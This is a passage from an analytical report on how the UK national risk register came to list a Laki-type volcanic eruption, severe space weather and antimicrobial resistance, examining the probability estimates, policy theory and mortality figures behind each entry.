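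Schmidt and colleagues based the eruption on the historical record and estimated the harm from modern knowledge of air pollution, so they did not need to assume that people today would die at the same rate as people in 1783. This is a sensible way to use an old event, but it leaves two large sources of error. The next eruption may release a different amount of gas, and months of volcanic pollution may affect health differently from ordinary pollution.

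Officials put the likelihood of the gas-rich scenario between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20 over five years. The British Geological Survey's estimate for Icelandic fissure eruptions gives a rough check on this. On average, one that produces more than a cubic kilometre of lava occurs about every 270 years. At a constant rate, the five-year probability is:

1 − e^(−5/270) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%

This is within the official band. Laki was much larger than the one-cubic-kilometre threshold, so an eruption of its size should be less likely than 1.8%. But even a once-in-1,000-years event has a five-year probability of about 0.5%, the bottom of the band.

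Much of the detailed work came after the listing. *UK Hazard Assessment for a Laki-type Volcanic Eruption* (Witham, Felton and colleagues, 2014) describes how scientists and Cabinet Office officials were still developing the reasonable worst-case scenario two years later. They combined published research with a structured survey of experts to define the eruption's properties and their uncertainties. They then ran two atmospheric models to see whether sulphur and other gases would exceed health limits near the ground, what concentrations aircraft would meet, and how acid fallout would affect ecosystems.

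Preliminary results suggested that sulphur dioxide, which earlier research had paid less attention to, could itself harm people, as well as the sulphate particles that Schmidt had studied. The government had therefore given the hazard one of its highest priorities before the damage was fully understood. It could do so because Laki had shown that the mechanism was real, and the remaining questions were mainly about how large the effects would be.

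### Why the eruption mattered when the science had not changed

Political scientists have developed two ideas that help explain this sequence. The first is the focusing event, which Thomas Birkland studied in *After Disaster* (1997). Focusing events are sudden, relatively rare and harmful, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. They give people who already want action a vivid example and make the problem harder for officials to put off.

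John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about when attention leads to a decision. Kingdon argued that awareness of a problem, work on possible solutions and changes in politics develop largely separately. Occasionally they come together and open a policy window, a short period in which advocates can attach an existing proposal to a problem that suddenly matters.

Eyjafjallajökull fits Birkland's definition closely. Volcanologists knew little more about the general danger in May 2010 than in March, but ministers had learned what closing the airspace cost, and MPs had a reason to ask why the assessment had no entry for ash. Insurance Day's *Add volcano ash to list of threats UK is exposed to* reports that one advocate, University College London's Institute for Risk and Disaster Reduction, called for ash to be added to the national register.

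Other changes to the register followed visible events. In 2012 the Cabinet Office cited recent events among its reasons for the new social disruption and industrial action categories. In 2013 officials added severe wildfires, giving as an example a forest fire that reached the edge of Bracknell, a town west of London, in May 2011. This pattern supports Birkland's account, although a proper test would also need a list of dramatic events that led to no new entry.

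The inclusion of the Laki scenario is harder to explain by focusing events alone, since no recent eruption had demonstrated that kind of harm. Kingdon's account explains it better, because the ash crisis led officials to consult geologists and meteorologists about volcanic risks in general, and these experts could then draw their attention to gas-rich eruptions. Kingdon's term for this is "spillover", where success on one issue makes success on a neighbouring one more likely.

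The solution was also unusually easy to adopt because officials already reviewed the National Risk Assessment every year and could add an eruption without a new law or institution. The political part of Kingdon's account is less convincing here. A general election brought in a new government in May 2010, but neither the committee's findings nor the official explanations of the listing show that this made the difference. The ash crisis might well have led to the same entries under the old government.

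### The Blackett Review

In autumn 2010, while the Commons committee was still taking evidence, Beddington convened a panel of outside experts to consider how the government could avoid being surprised by rare disasters. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned the work. The panel met three times over nine months, and the Government Office for Science published the *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* in January 2012.

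The panel thought that a wide enough range of experts, consulted in a structured way, could identify most high-impact, low-probability risks and estimate how likely they were. It also saw reasons they might fail. Experts often avoid scenarios outside their specialism, and they may dismiss an idea because their colleagues consider it too improbable. Scientists also fear being wrong in public, and their usual statistical tests are designed more to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real dangers, a caution that is useful in journal articles but can be harmful in emergency planning.

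Volcanic ash was only partly a failure of this kind, because earth scientists had spoken up about it. The more relevant recommendations were about making sure the government heard from experts. The panel wanted experts from appropriate disciplines to scrutinise the National Risk Assessment more closely, and departments to keep databases of experts for each of their risks. It also asked the government to improve its early-warning systems, use probabilistic analysis where available and consider emergencies that could trigger or worsen one another.

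Another of the 11 recommendations was to learn from near misses, in which a serious risk almost materialises. A review of near misses might have included the British Airways flight of 1982, when ash stopped every engine on a large jet before the aircraft recovered. That incident, together with a map of Icelandic volcanoes and European flight paths, would have provided most of the evidence needed to justify planning.

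The panel left the government to assess each recommendation in more detail, and it is difficult to trace any later reform to this review alone. The Laki work used the kind of expert judgement that the panel favoured, and Willy Aspinall, a panel member, was a co-author. The specialist panels and linked scenarios in the current British system also resemble what the review proposed. But the Commons committee had already made some of the same arguments, and officials revised the system several more times after the review.

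An annex to the review sets out the entry test used at the time. A hazard that met the legal definition and the thresholds could qualify either by adding something new about the consequences of emergencies or by being severe enough that ministers needed to decide whether it required its own plan. The second route left more room for a hazard like Laki than a test based only on new consequences would have. By 2013 officials had rejected significant asteroid strikes on populated parts of the UK and significant British earthquakes because these did not meet the likelihood or impact criteria.

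Those hazards had at least been assessed, but others might have been missing for the same reason as ash. Hapgood, Angling and colleagues write in *Development of Space Weather Reasonable Worst-Case Scenarios for the UK National Risk Assessment* that reviews after the eruption found its effects would have been much smaller if officials had used existing science. This led officials to ask which other natural hazards had never been assessed despite credible evidence that they could cause severe disruption, and they quickly settled on severe space weather.

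## Severe space weather, 2010–2026

British officials began discussing solar storms in May 2010, the month after volcanic ash closed the country's airspace. Scientists had observed these storms for 150 years, but no country that relied on satellites, microchips and high-voltage power lines had yet experienced a very strong one.

### How the Sun disrupts technology

A solar flare is a burst of electromagnetic energy that reaches Earth in about eight and a half minutes. Its X-rays cause the upper atmosphere on the daylit side of Earth to absorb the high-frequency radio signals that aircraft use over oceans. The Sun also emits bursts of radio noise, which can drown out satellite navigation signals and interfere with radar. In November 2015 one of these bursts produced false echoes on air traffic control radars in several European countries, and the control system for southern Sweden shut down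 for several hours.

Fast charged particles can arrive within minutes or hours of an eruption. They wear out satellites' solar panels and corrupt computer memory. The most energetic ones set off showers of secondary radiation in the atmosphere, which can reach aircraft and sometimes the ground.

The main danger to power grids comes from coronal mass ejections, huge clouds of magnetised gas that take between 18 hours and four days to reach Earth. If a cloud's magnetic field points the opposite way to Earth's, energy flows into the space around the planet and causes a geomagnetic storm, but if the two fields line up, the cloud has little effect. Forecasters can see a cloud leave the Sun, but they can reliably estimate its intensity only about half an hour before it arrives, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending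 watchdog.

During a geomagnetic storm, Earth's magnetic field changes quickly, which drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines, pipelines and railway tracks. In a power grid, these currents can overheat transformers and make the voltage unstable until part of the network shuts down.

### Why the Carrington event did little harm

On 1 September 1859 two astronomers, Richard Carrington and Richard Hodgson, separately saw an intense solar flare. The geomagnetic storm that followed, known as the Carrington event, is probably the largest on record. People saw auroras in the tropics, and telegraph machines reportedly gave their operators electric shocks and started small fires. The storm had little else to damage because the telegraph was then the only long-distance electrical network.

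A storm in May 1921, which recent estimates put at about the same overall strength, disrupted telegraphs, radio and railway signals. The storm of March 1989 was weaker, but it tripped the safety systems of Quebec's electricity network and left six million people without power for nine hours. Hapgood (2015), in *Space weather*, calls space weather an insidious hazard because it grew through the technologies people adopted, without any change in nature.

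Operators can learn to protect their technology, so having more of it does not always mean more damage. In May 2024 the largest storm since 2003 reached the top category of the international scale, yet its effects were minor. Some operators had taken precautions, and nobody knows exactly how much harm those prevented.

### From discussion to entry

People outside the British government had already argued for taking severe space weather seriously. In 2008 the US National Research Council published a workshop report on its social and economic effects, which included an estimate that a very large geomagnetic storm could cost the United States $1–2 trillion in the first year. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a report for businesses in 2010. The American report had been out for two years when the ash cloud led British officials to look for hazards they had missed, so good arguments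 alone had not been enough to get space weather assessed.

In November 2010 scientists and engineers formed the Space Environment Impacts Expert Group, an independent body that advises the government. Its members came from organisations such as the Met Office (the national weather service), the British Antarctic Survey and the Civil Aviation Authority. Space weather entered the classified National Risk Assessment in 2011, according to *UK Space Weather Strategy linking research to operations* (Hapgood, Rees and colleagues, 2013), a set of slides by scientists and a Cabinet Office official. The government added space weather to the public register in January 2012, using the Carrington event as the model for the reasonable worst-case scenario.

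In March, the Associated Press article *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK* (Lawless, 2012) reported the new entry. According to TechRadar's *Solar flares alongside terrorist attacks in UK civil emergencies list*, Mark Gibbs of the Met Office was on the panel that added the hazard. He thought the threat to the electricity supply was potentially the biggest risk of all.

Several later accounts say that space weather joined the public register in 2011. They include the National Audit Office report and *UK scientists help plan for the effects of solar storms on Earth*, a news release from UKRI, the national research funder. This date probably reflects a confusion between the register and the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office explained that the 2012 register drew on the 2011 assessment. The UK government described the 2012 edition as the second revision since 2008, and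 the first appeared in 2010, so there was no public edition in 2011.

*Recent Space Weather Activities and Plans in the UK* (Hapgood, 2012) lists two House of Commons inquiries that covered space weather. The Science and Technology Committee covered it in a March 2011 report that also criticised the government over volcanic ash. The Defence Committee reported in February 2012 on electromagnetic pulses, which, like space weather, can damage electronics. Officials had started work on space weather before either report came out, so MPs did not put it on the agenda, though they may have helped to sustain the work.

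Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Mike Hapgood, a space scientist at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, chairs the expert group, and his paper with colleagues describes scenarios that the group wrote. Paul Cannon, a co-author, led a 2013 Royal Academy of Engineering study that supplied many of the damage estimates. Space scientists also had an interest in research funding. In his 2012 slides, Hapgood noted "some lobbying" for a place in the European Union's next research programme and wanted more lobbying.

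The account may still be right. Its dates fit the Cabinet Office's documents, and other scientists can check the published research behind the scenarios. But the advisers themselves are the source for the claims that the reviews after the ash cloud quickly identified space weather as an important issue and that policymakers "much appreciated" their advice.

### One scenario for each kind of infrastructure

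The expert group had to describe solar storms as scenarios that British officials could plan for. It published the first set in 2012 and revised it in 2016, 2020 and January 2026. The group agreed the format with the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that then ran the risk assessment.

Each scenario deals with one kind of infrastructure, such as the power grid or satellite navigation, or one kind of effect on it. The group first identifies the physical quantity that does the damage and explains why it matters. It then gives a reasonable worst-case value, usually one that might occur about once a century, and says how large an area the conditions would cover and how long they would last. The group also records its source for the value, preferably peer-reviewed research, and judges how good the evidence is and what further work would improve it.

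This format is useful because an engineer can calculate what happens to a transformer when the magnetic field changes at a stated rate, but can do little with a warning about "another Carrington event". Officials can also take the relevant scenario to a grid operator or an airline without explaining the rest of solar physics.

The group chose a frequency of once a century because governments often use it as a benchmark. It also considered rarer events where the consequences might be catastrophic, such as at a nuclear power station. The examples below come from the paper by Hapgood and colleagues.

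| What is at risk | What does the damage | Reasonable worst case | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Rapid change in the magnetic field | 4,000–5,000 nanotesla per minute, in bursts of 1–2 minutes | Statistical extrapolation from magnetic records |
| Satellite navigation | Differences in signal delay between nearby places | An error of 800 mm per kilometre between two receivers | Double the value from measured storms |
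| Radio and radar | Radio noise from the Sun | 2 million solar flux units for 20 minutes | Roughly double the record burst of December 2006 |
| Satellite electronics | High-energy particles | About 2.4 times the worst events of the space age | Interpolation between modern and ancient events |
| Satellite surfaces | Build-up of electric charge | No once-a-century value yet | Severe conditions already observed |

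These values vary considerably in quality. For satellite navigation, the group knew that the storms in its data were smaller than the Carrington event, so it doubled the measured value. This is a reasonable guess, and readers of the scenario can see how the group made it. For surface charging, the group admitted that it could not yet define an extreme case. One overall score for "severe space weather" would have hidden these differences.

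In 2017, with government encouragement, the group began to add a scenario for public behaviour. The scenario has no numerical worst case, because the Carrington event came before most modern technology and is a poor guide to how people would react today. The group instead used research on other infrastructure failures, in which communities usually helped one another. It also expected people to stockpile petrol, bottled water and food, which could itself cause shortages.

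When the hazard is divided by infrastructure, planners who read only their own scenario may assume that everything else still works. But the same solar eruptions can disrupt several systems within hours or days. In November 1960, a geomagnetic storm and a radiation storm from separate eruptions began almost simultaneously. The group therefore tells officials to consider the scenarios together. Space weather ranks as a significant risk in the national register partly because it could cause many problems at once.

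### The power grid in numbers

Scientists measure the threat to the grid by how fast the horizontal part of the magnetic field changes, in nanotesla per minute. The highest rate recorded in the UK is 1,100, during the 1989 storm. Instruments in southern Sweden recorded 2,700 in July 1982. The UK record covers only a few decades, so its maximum is probably well below what a once-a-century storm could produce.

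Researchers estimated that value using extreme value statistics, a method that fits a curve to the largest measurements and extends it beyond them. The expert group then took the top of the 95% confidence interval as its worst case, which gave 4,000–5,000 nanotesla per minute for a period of 100 years and 8,000–9,000 for 200 years. A change of 5,000 nanotesla in one minute is about a tenth of the normal strength of Britain's magnetic field.

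Taking the top of the interval is cautious, but it makes the label "once a century" slightly misleading. The best estimate of the 100-year value is lower, so a burst of 5,000 nanotesla per minute should be rarer than once a century. Cannon's study described it as a one-in-100-to-200-year event.

Engineers then have to estimate how much electric current the magnetic change would produce, which depends on the rock under the grid, the surrounding sea and the layout of the network. Models suggest that a burst of 5,000 nanotesla per minute could push hundreds of amps through a substation. The burst might last only a minute or two but could cover a large part of the country, and a severe storm can produce several over a few days.

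Hapgood and colleagues quote estimates from Cannon's study that this would damage about six large transformers in England and Wales and seven in Scotland. Repairs would take weeks or months. Most places would lose power for a few hours at worst, because the grid has spare equipment and alternative routes. But about two of the grid's 600-plus nodes, where the national network connects to local supplies, could be cut off for much longer. That would be a severe local emergency, though far from a national blackout.

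The journalist Joshua Chambers reported in *Civil Service World* that each transformer costs £3 million, so replacing all 13 would cost about £39 million. The main losses in a severe storm would come from disruption to electricity, flights and satellite services.

These figures are still uncertain, partly because scientists do not fully understand the short, extreme bursts. The National Audit Office reports that the estimated direct risk to some parts of the electricity system is lower in early results from a newer assessment. But the system is becoming more vulnerable to failures of telecommunications and data services. Grid operators have four monitors that measure these currents and plan to have more than 100.

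### Evidence from AD 774

For radiation storms, the most important new evidence came from tree rings. When high-energy particles from the Sun hit the atmosphere, they create radioactive forms of carbon, beryllium and chlorine. Trees absorb the carbon, and the other two settle in polar ice. In 2012, the year of the first scenarios, Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sharp rise in radioactive carbon in tree rings from AD 774–775.

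Later studies of ice cores indicated that one radiation storm was about 30 times as large as the storm of February 1956, the largest that scientists have measured directly, and that another, in AD 994, was about 15 times as large. Direct measurements began only in 1942, so the ice cores extended the record from decades to more than a thousand years.

The expert group used the old storms to revise its radiation scenarios. It had data on many small and medium storms from modern instruments and on a few enormous ones from tree rings and ice cores, so it could now estimate the sizes in between. It estimated that a once-a-century storm would be about 2.4 times as large as the 1956 storm, and a once-in-1,000-years storm about 20 times as large.

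The group used the 1956 storm as a reference for estimating the radiation dose on one long flight near the pole. A repeat would give people on board about 7 millisieverts, compared with an annual limit of 20 for European aircrew. A once-in-150-years storm could give people on board 28 millisieverts, and a once-in-1,000-years storm 150. Even the highest dose would not make anyone ill immediately, but it would raise their lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about one percentage point. Airlines could reduce the dose by flying lower if they had enough warning and fuel.

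The Carrington event of 1859 left no clear trace in tree rings or ice cores. The flare was near the middle of the Sun's face, well placed to send a magnetic cloud towards Earth, but the most energetic particles that reach Earth tend to come from flares farther west. A planner who used 1859 as the worst case for every effect would therefore have underestimated the radiation. Because the scenarios treat each physical effect separately, the group could revise its radiation estimates without changing those for the power grid.

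### How likely is another Carrington event?

If a storm of this size happens on average once a century, its probability in the register's five-year period is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

This is just below 5%, the boundary between likelihood scores of 3 and 4. In 2025 the government gave severe space weather a score of 4, which covers 5–25%. The 2012 register had used a wider band, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 (5–50%).

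In a much-discussed 2012 estimate, the space physicist Pete Riley put the probability of a Carrington-sized storm within ten years at about 12%. The record contains too few storms that large to calculate their frequency directly, so he looked at how quickly storms become rarer as they get bigger and extended the pattern to Carrington-sized ones. He assumed that the pattern followed a power law, a type of curve on which very large events remain fairly common.

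Riley and Jeffrey Love estimated the probability again in 2017. They got 10.3% over ten years with a power law and 3.0% with a lognormal curve, which falls away faster at the extreme end. Both estimates had large uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval for the power law ran from 0.9% to 18.7%. The table converts these estimates to the register's period, assuming the risk is constant.

| Estimate | Over ten years | Over five years |
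|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | 6.2% |
| Riley and Love, 2017, power law | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| Riley and Love, 2017, lognormal | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| UK government, 2025 | 10–44% | 5–25% |

A simple count has similar problems. The storms of 1859 and 1921 are two events in the 167 years from 1859 to 2025, which gives a five-year probability of 5.8%. But people usually start the count in 1859 because there was a great storm that year, and this biases the result upwards. Starting in 1860 leaves one event in 166 years, which lowers the probability to 3.0% and the likelihood score from 4 to 3.

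The lower end of the official band is therefore easy to defend, but the upper end is not. A five-year probability of 25% would mean a storm about every 17 years. At that rate, the chance of no such storm between 1922 and 2025 would be about 1 in 400. But the bands are fixed, so officials who think the probability is 6% have to choose 5–25%. They may also be counting storms slightly weaker than the Carrington event, since the scenario requires only roughly the same magnitude.

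In July 2012, six months after the public register came out, a storm comparable to the Carrington event left the Sun and missed Earth. The eruption supports the view that such storms are a present danger, but it does not show how often one will hit Earth.

### What listing changed

Listing severe space weather as a national risk led the Met Office to take responsibility for assessing it. In April 2013, the Met Office and the Cabinet Office set up a temporary project board to prepare for a severe storm. The government wrote a preparedness strategy in 2014 and updated it in 2015, when responsibility moved to the business department, according to SpaceRef's *UK Government Space Weather Preparedness Strategy* (2015).

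The most visible result is the Met Office's Space Weather Operations Centre, which opened in 2014 and operates around the clock. Chambers reports that the Met Office began building its forecasting service after the government classified space weather as a national risk. The centre's budget was only £6.7 million in 2025–26, but the National Audit Office found that forecasters in other countries respect it and draw on its expertise. It depends heavily on American satellites, and five of the nine it mainly uses have passed their planned lifetimes. Britain has committed about £300 million to Vigil, a European satellite that should improve forecasts after its planned launch in 2031.

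Listing also helped officials argue for money. In the 2025 Spending Review, the Cabinet Office for the first time asked departments which of their bids would reduce risks in the national assessment. Severe space weather was a large part of the case for five packages, and the science department told auditors that all five had since been funded. Some protection came before the listing. National Grid, which runs the transmission network in England and Wales, had worked on the problem since the Quebec blackout, and since 2003 it has required new transformers to withstand the currents that space weather induces.

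Other preparations are weaker. Cannon's study called for a permanent board to lead all British work on space weather, and in 2013 the Cabinet Office was still considering it. In March 2026 the auditors found that roles were still unclear. Four public bodies shared the formal responsibilities. The energy department coordinated the work with the equivalent of half a full-time employee until April 2025, then handed it to the science department. The cross-government steering group was supposed to meet every quarter, but the auditors saw no evidence of a meeting between December 2024 and November 2025.

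The coordinating department could ask others to prepare but could not require them to. In 2023 the energy department requested summaries of response plans for 14 sectors and received six. Only the aviation summary described specific planning for space weather, although the electricity industry also had such plans. Officials also spent more than two years looking for a team to take charge of possible damage to microelectronics, but none had agreed by the time of the audit because the problem did not clearly belong to any existing team.

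The government has also never stated how resilient it wants the country to be. Its 2021 strategy contained 12 commitments but no target level of resilience and no cost estimate. Without a target, officials cannot show whether they are spending the right amount.

A better estimate of the damage would help them set one. In 2022 the Met Office put the cost of a Carrington-sized storm to the UK at about £9 billion, but the National Audit Office considers this figure uncertain. Current estimates assume that satellite navigation would fail completely. In a real storm the signal would come and go, and would sometimes be wrong. This could be less costly than a complete failure, or more dangerous for users who do not notice the errors.

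The government has tested its plans mainly through discussion exercises. The energy department ran three in 2024, and one showed that there were no arrangements for warning the local groups of emergency services and councils that would handle much of the response. Officials had planned to run full simulations next but postponed them in December 2024 because departments had made too little progress on their plans. The storms of May 2024 and November 2025 tested forecasting and communication, but neither storm was severe enough to test the rest of the plans.

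Part of this delay comes from a reasonable choice of priorities. The government holds one large national exercise a year, and recent ones have covered a pandemic and a nationwide power failure, which could do more harm than a solar storm. But Australia and the United States have both run space weather simulations. The National Audit Office recommended that Britain hold one with industry and local responders within three years. It could take place as late as 2029, 18 years after the hazard entered the national assessment.

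## Antimicrobial resistance, 2013–2025

Britain added volcanic ash and space weather to its risk register after the crisis of April 2010 showed officials what they had missed. No comparable crisis drew attention to antimicrobial resistance (AMR), although drug-resistant infections were already killing people every year, most of them elderly. The campaign to add AMR to the register relied instead on Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer for England.

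Microbes become resistant through evolution. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria, and any that survive multiply and pass on whatever protected them. Heavier use of antibiotics speeds this up, so an unnecessary prescription can do harm even if the patient never notices. For decades doctors could switch to a newer drug when an old one failed. But the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025) found that all but one of the antibiotic classes in use were discovered between 1928 and 1987. A new antibiotic can cost more than $1 billion to develop, and the company might sell very little of it because doctors would want to save a good one for the most serious cases.

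### A campaign from inside the government

Davies used the second volume of her *Annual Report of the Chief Medical Officer*, published in March 2013, to press for action on infectious disease. Specialists from universities, hospitals and public agencies reviewed the evidence, and she turned their findings into 17 recommendations.

Much of the evidence was about which bacteria were now causing harm. Hospitals had cut infections with MRSA, the best-known "superbug", by about 85% since 2003–04, and it accounted for only 1.6% of bloodstream infections. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, accounted for about 36%. About 30% of patients infected with multi-resistant *E. coli* apparently died, compared with 15% of those whose infections still responded to antibiotics. Some of that difference may be because patients with resistant infections are often sicker to begin with. *E. coli* belongs to a large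 group called Gram-negative bacteria. The specialists estimated that 5,000 patients a year died of Gram-negative sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that half of them had a resistant organism.

The steepest rise was in resistance to carbapenems, antibiotics that doctors try to save for infections other drugs cannot treat. Some gut bacteria produce carbapenemase, an enzyme that helps them resist these drugs. According to Public Health England's *More infections becoming resistant to antibiotics*, laboratories confirmed three reports of such bacteria in 2003 and 800 in 2012, a doubling roughly every 13 months.

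These were laboratory reports, not deaths, and some of the increase may have come from more testing. Doctors could still treat the patients with other antibiotics. But the trend was a good reason to act early, because a problem that doubles every year or so soon becomes much larger than the current total.

Davies described resistance in much stronger language than most official reports use. In the UK government press release *Antimicrobial resistance poses ‘catastrophic threat’, says Chief Medical Officer*, she warned that within 20 years anyone might die from an ordinary infection after minor surgery, but she did not say how likely this was. In the report itself, she called resistance a "ticking time bomb" and said it was arguably as important a threat as climate change.

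She also asked politicians to put AMR on the national risk register, by which she meant the classified National Security Risk Assessment. She had already persuaded the Department of Health to add it to its own strategic risk register. In December 2012, the supervisory board of the environment department, which is responsible for antibiotics in farming, had agreed to do the same. She could therefore present the national listing as the next step after the two departmental ones.

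Davies had allies outside the health service. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, had worked on resistance since 2012, and she gave the main speech at a workshop it helped run in February 2013. On the day her report came out, Jennifer Cole announced RUSI's full support for putting resistance on the register in *The Danger of Antibiotics Resistance*. In May, Davies, Fowler and colleagues (2013) presented the report to the medical profession in *Annual Report of the Chief Medical Officer*, published in *The Lancet*.

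RUSI's support mattered because the register is used for security and emergency planning, and people in that field might have seen resistant bacteria as a matter for hospitals. Cole (2015) later argued in *Antimicrobial resistance* that resistant bacteria were already causing problems for British military operations and might appeal to terrorists as weapons. Her simpler and better argument was that the legal definition of an emergency includes serious damage to human welfare, and resistance threatened to kill far more people than terrorism did.

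### What officials did in 2015

Accounts disagree on when antibiotic resistance was added to the national register. In April 2013 Public Health England said that Davies had already added it, although she had only recommended doing so. *The challenge of antimicrobial resistance*, a House of Commons Library briefing published two years later, dated the addition to the register's 2015 edition.

The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1*, published on 27 March 2015, described antimicrobial resistance as a serious longer-term challenge but "not a risk identified and assessed within the NRR". It discussed resistance in several paragraphs but did not place it on the risk matrix. Cole reports that this decision followed long consultations within government. She contrasts resistance with volcanic eruptions and wildfires, which tend to get their own place on the matrix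 once they have happened.

The rules in the 2015 edition provide a good explanation. To qualify, an emergency had to be an event that would require the government to intervene, and it had to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, which is the same as the older guide's 1 in 100,000 a year. Officials left out problems "not confined to single events", such as climate change and organised crime, and considered their effects within other entries. For instance, resistance would make an influenza pandemic deadlier because some influenza patients also catch bacterial infections.

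Ordinary resistance was already under way. On the current British scales it would score 5 for likelihood, because it is certain to continue, and 5 for deaths, because it kills thousands of people a year. The matrix would therefore show it as more likely than a pandemic. But the score would be little use to emergency planners, because there would be no moment to activate a plan. The measures that help most, such as prescribing fewer antibiotics, have to begin years before the worst harm. Officials expected resistant infections to increase markedly over 20 years, but the register's assessment period was only five.

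The lack of a precedent was not the obstacle, because in the same edition officials made a widespread electricity failure one of their highest priorities while acknowledging that Britain had never had a national power failure.

They also did not exclude every gradual harm. They added "poor air quality events", episodes of a few days or weeks when pollution builds up. Polluted air also damages health between these episodes, but treating them as separate events made them fit the matrix. Britain had experienced such episodes in 2003, 2006 and 2011.

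Officials seem to have tried something similar with resistance. In the 2015 text they described a "widespread outbreak" in which about 200,000 people would catch a bacterial blood infection that existing drugs could not treat effectively, and around 80,000 of them might die. This reads like a reasonable worst-case scenario, and Cole attributes it to the method of the classified National Risk Assessment. Officials may therefore have drafted a full scenario and left it off the public matrix, but outsiders cannot check this.

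The scenario still brought AMR much of the publicity that a listing would have. BBC News' *Antibiotic resistance*, for example, put the 80,000 deaths in its headline, although officials had given no estimate of how likely the outbreak was.

### How officials and researchers counted the deaths

The published scenario contains only one visible calculation:

200,000 × 0.40 = 80,000 deaths

A fatality rate of 40% is higher than the 30% in Davies's report for multi-resistant *E. coli*, but not absurd for a worst case in which drugs have largely failed. The figure of 200,000 infections is harder to assess because officials did not publish how they derived it or say how long the outbreak would last. Gram-negative bacteria often reach the blood from a patient's own gut or urinary tract, so a sudden national outbreak is a rather odd way to describe the danger they pose. A planner would need to know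 which bacterium was involved and how it spread before using the figure to estimate, for example, how many isolation rooms would be needed.

The estimate of current deaths was weaker still. Davies often said that resistance killed 5,000 people a year in the UK. When journalists asked for the source of this figure, the Department of Health described two calculations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Superbugs killing twice as many people as government says* (2016) sets out both.

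In one calculation, the department took an American estimate of 23,000 deaths a year, scaled it to the UK, which has about 20% of the US population, and rounded the result up from 4,600 to 5,000. In the other, it took a 2009 estimate of 25,000 deaths in Europe and derived 2,500 for the UK by a method it did not explain. It then doubled that number because the European estimate was old and covered only five kinds of bacteria. The second calculation matches the first only because of this doubling, so the match is weaker confirmation than it appears.

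Critics thought the true number was much higher than 5,000. The American estimate relied mostly on a survey in 11 states, and an adviser at the agency that produced it had compared it to an impressionist painting. Ron Daniels, the head of the UK Sepsis Trust, put British deaths from drug-resistant sepsis alone at nearly 12,000 a year. Hospital records showed that at least 6,060 people who died in English hospitals in one year had been carrying or infected with resistant bacteria. The department replied that its figure was "plausible".

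The critics were right that the department's method was poor, but their own counts included deaths that resistance did not cause. Suppose, as in Davies's report, that 30 of 100 patients with a resistant *E. coli* infection die. About 15 of the 100 would have died even if their infections had been treatable, so resistance is associated with 30 deaths but caused only about 15. Daniels multiplied sepsis deaths by the share of bacteria that were resistant, which gives an estimate of associated deaths. The hospital records were broader still, because they included people who carried resistant bacteria but died of something unrelated, such as a heart attack.

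More recent estimates, which the National Audit Office uses, separate the two. Resistance directly causes about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and contributes to about 35,200. The earlier figure of 5,000 was too low on either definition, though it was closer to the number of direct deaths than its weak basis gave reason to expect. Figures still vary widely depending on what is counted. According to *Antimicrobial resistance*, the Public Accounts Committee's web page for a 2025 inquiry, 67,000 people had resistant infections in 2023, and 2,200 of them died.

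### Ten million deaths a year

The most influential number came from the Review on Antimicrobial Resistance, which Prime Minister David Cameron announced in July 2014. The government commissioned it jointly with the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and chose the economist Jim O'Neill to lead it. O'Neill later told MPs he had known nothing about the subject before.

The O'Neill Review estimated in its first paper, in December 2014, that resistance caused 700,000 deaths a year worldwide. It projected that if governments left the problem unchecked, resistance would kill 10 million people a year by 2050, more than cancer kills, and would cost the world economy a cumulative $100 trillion. The projection covered drug-resistant malaria, HIV and tuberculosis as well as common bacterial infections.

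In 2016 the infection researchers Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth criticised these figures in *PLOS Medicine*. They agreed that resistance was a serious problem, but objected that the review had estimated current deaths from limited surveillance data, then applied large assumed increases to get a figure for 2050. Errors in the estimate and in the assumptions would both carry through to the result, so they doubted that such a projection was much use.

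The review's figure of 10 million assumed that the world would do little about resistance, and it was meant to persuade governments to act. Better data did not exist in 2014, and waiting for them would have delayed the review by many years. This is a fair defence of making the calculation, but a weaker defence of its later use, since people often repeated the figure without the assumption.

A large international research group has since produced much more detailed estimates. In 2022 Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that bacterial resistance directly caused about 1.3 million deaths in 2019. A second *Lancet* paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), included forecasts to 2050. The table uses the National Audit Office's rounded figures for these studies.

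| Estimate of deaths a year worldwide | Recent | 2050 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill Review, 2014 | 700,000 | 10 million | 14-fold |
| *Lancet* studies, deaths that resistance directly causes | 1.3 million | 1.9 million | 1.5-fold |
| *Lancet* studies, deaths to which it contributes | 5 million | 8.2 million | 1.6-fold |

The O'Neill review's 10 million is more comparable to the 1.9 million than to the 8.2 million, because both estimate deaths due to resistance. The 1.9 million is about a fifth of the review's figure. The review seems to have underestimated the current harm and greatly overestimated how quickly it would grow. The comparison is imperfect, because the *Lancet* studies cover only bacteria and forecast the likely course of events, not a world without countermeasures.

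O'Neill acknowledged some of this in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), telling MPs that his team had done its work in 18 months and that the later research went much deeper. He was slightly surprised that resistance appeared to have been growing at a fairly stable rate in rich countries. It was getting dramatically worse in poorer ones.

The old figures nevertheless remain in use. The Public Accounts Committee quoted 10 million deaths by 2050 on its inquiry page, attributing the prediction to the United Nations, and the UK government included the $100 trillion in its 2025 analysis of chronic risks. This is understandable, because AMR has had no memorable disaster. O'Neill complained at the same hearing that resistance is never on the ten o'clock news, and a very large number is one of the few ways to get it there. But officials may then compare AMR with other hazards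 using an advocate's scenario.

### From the register to the chronic risks

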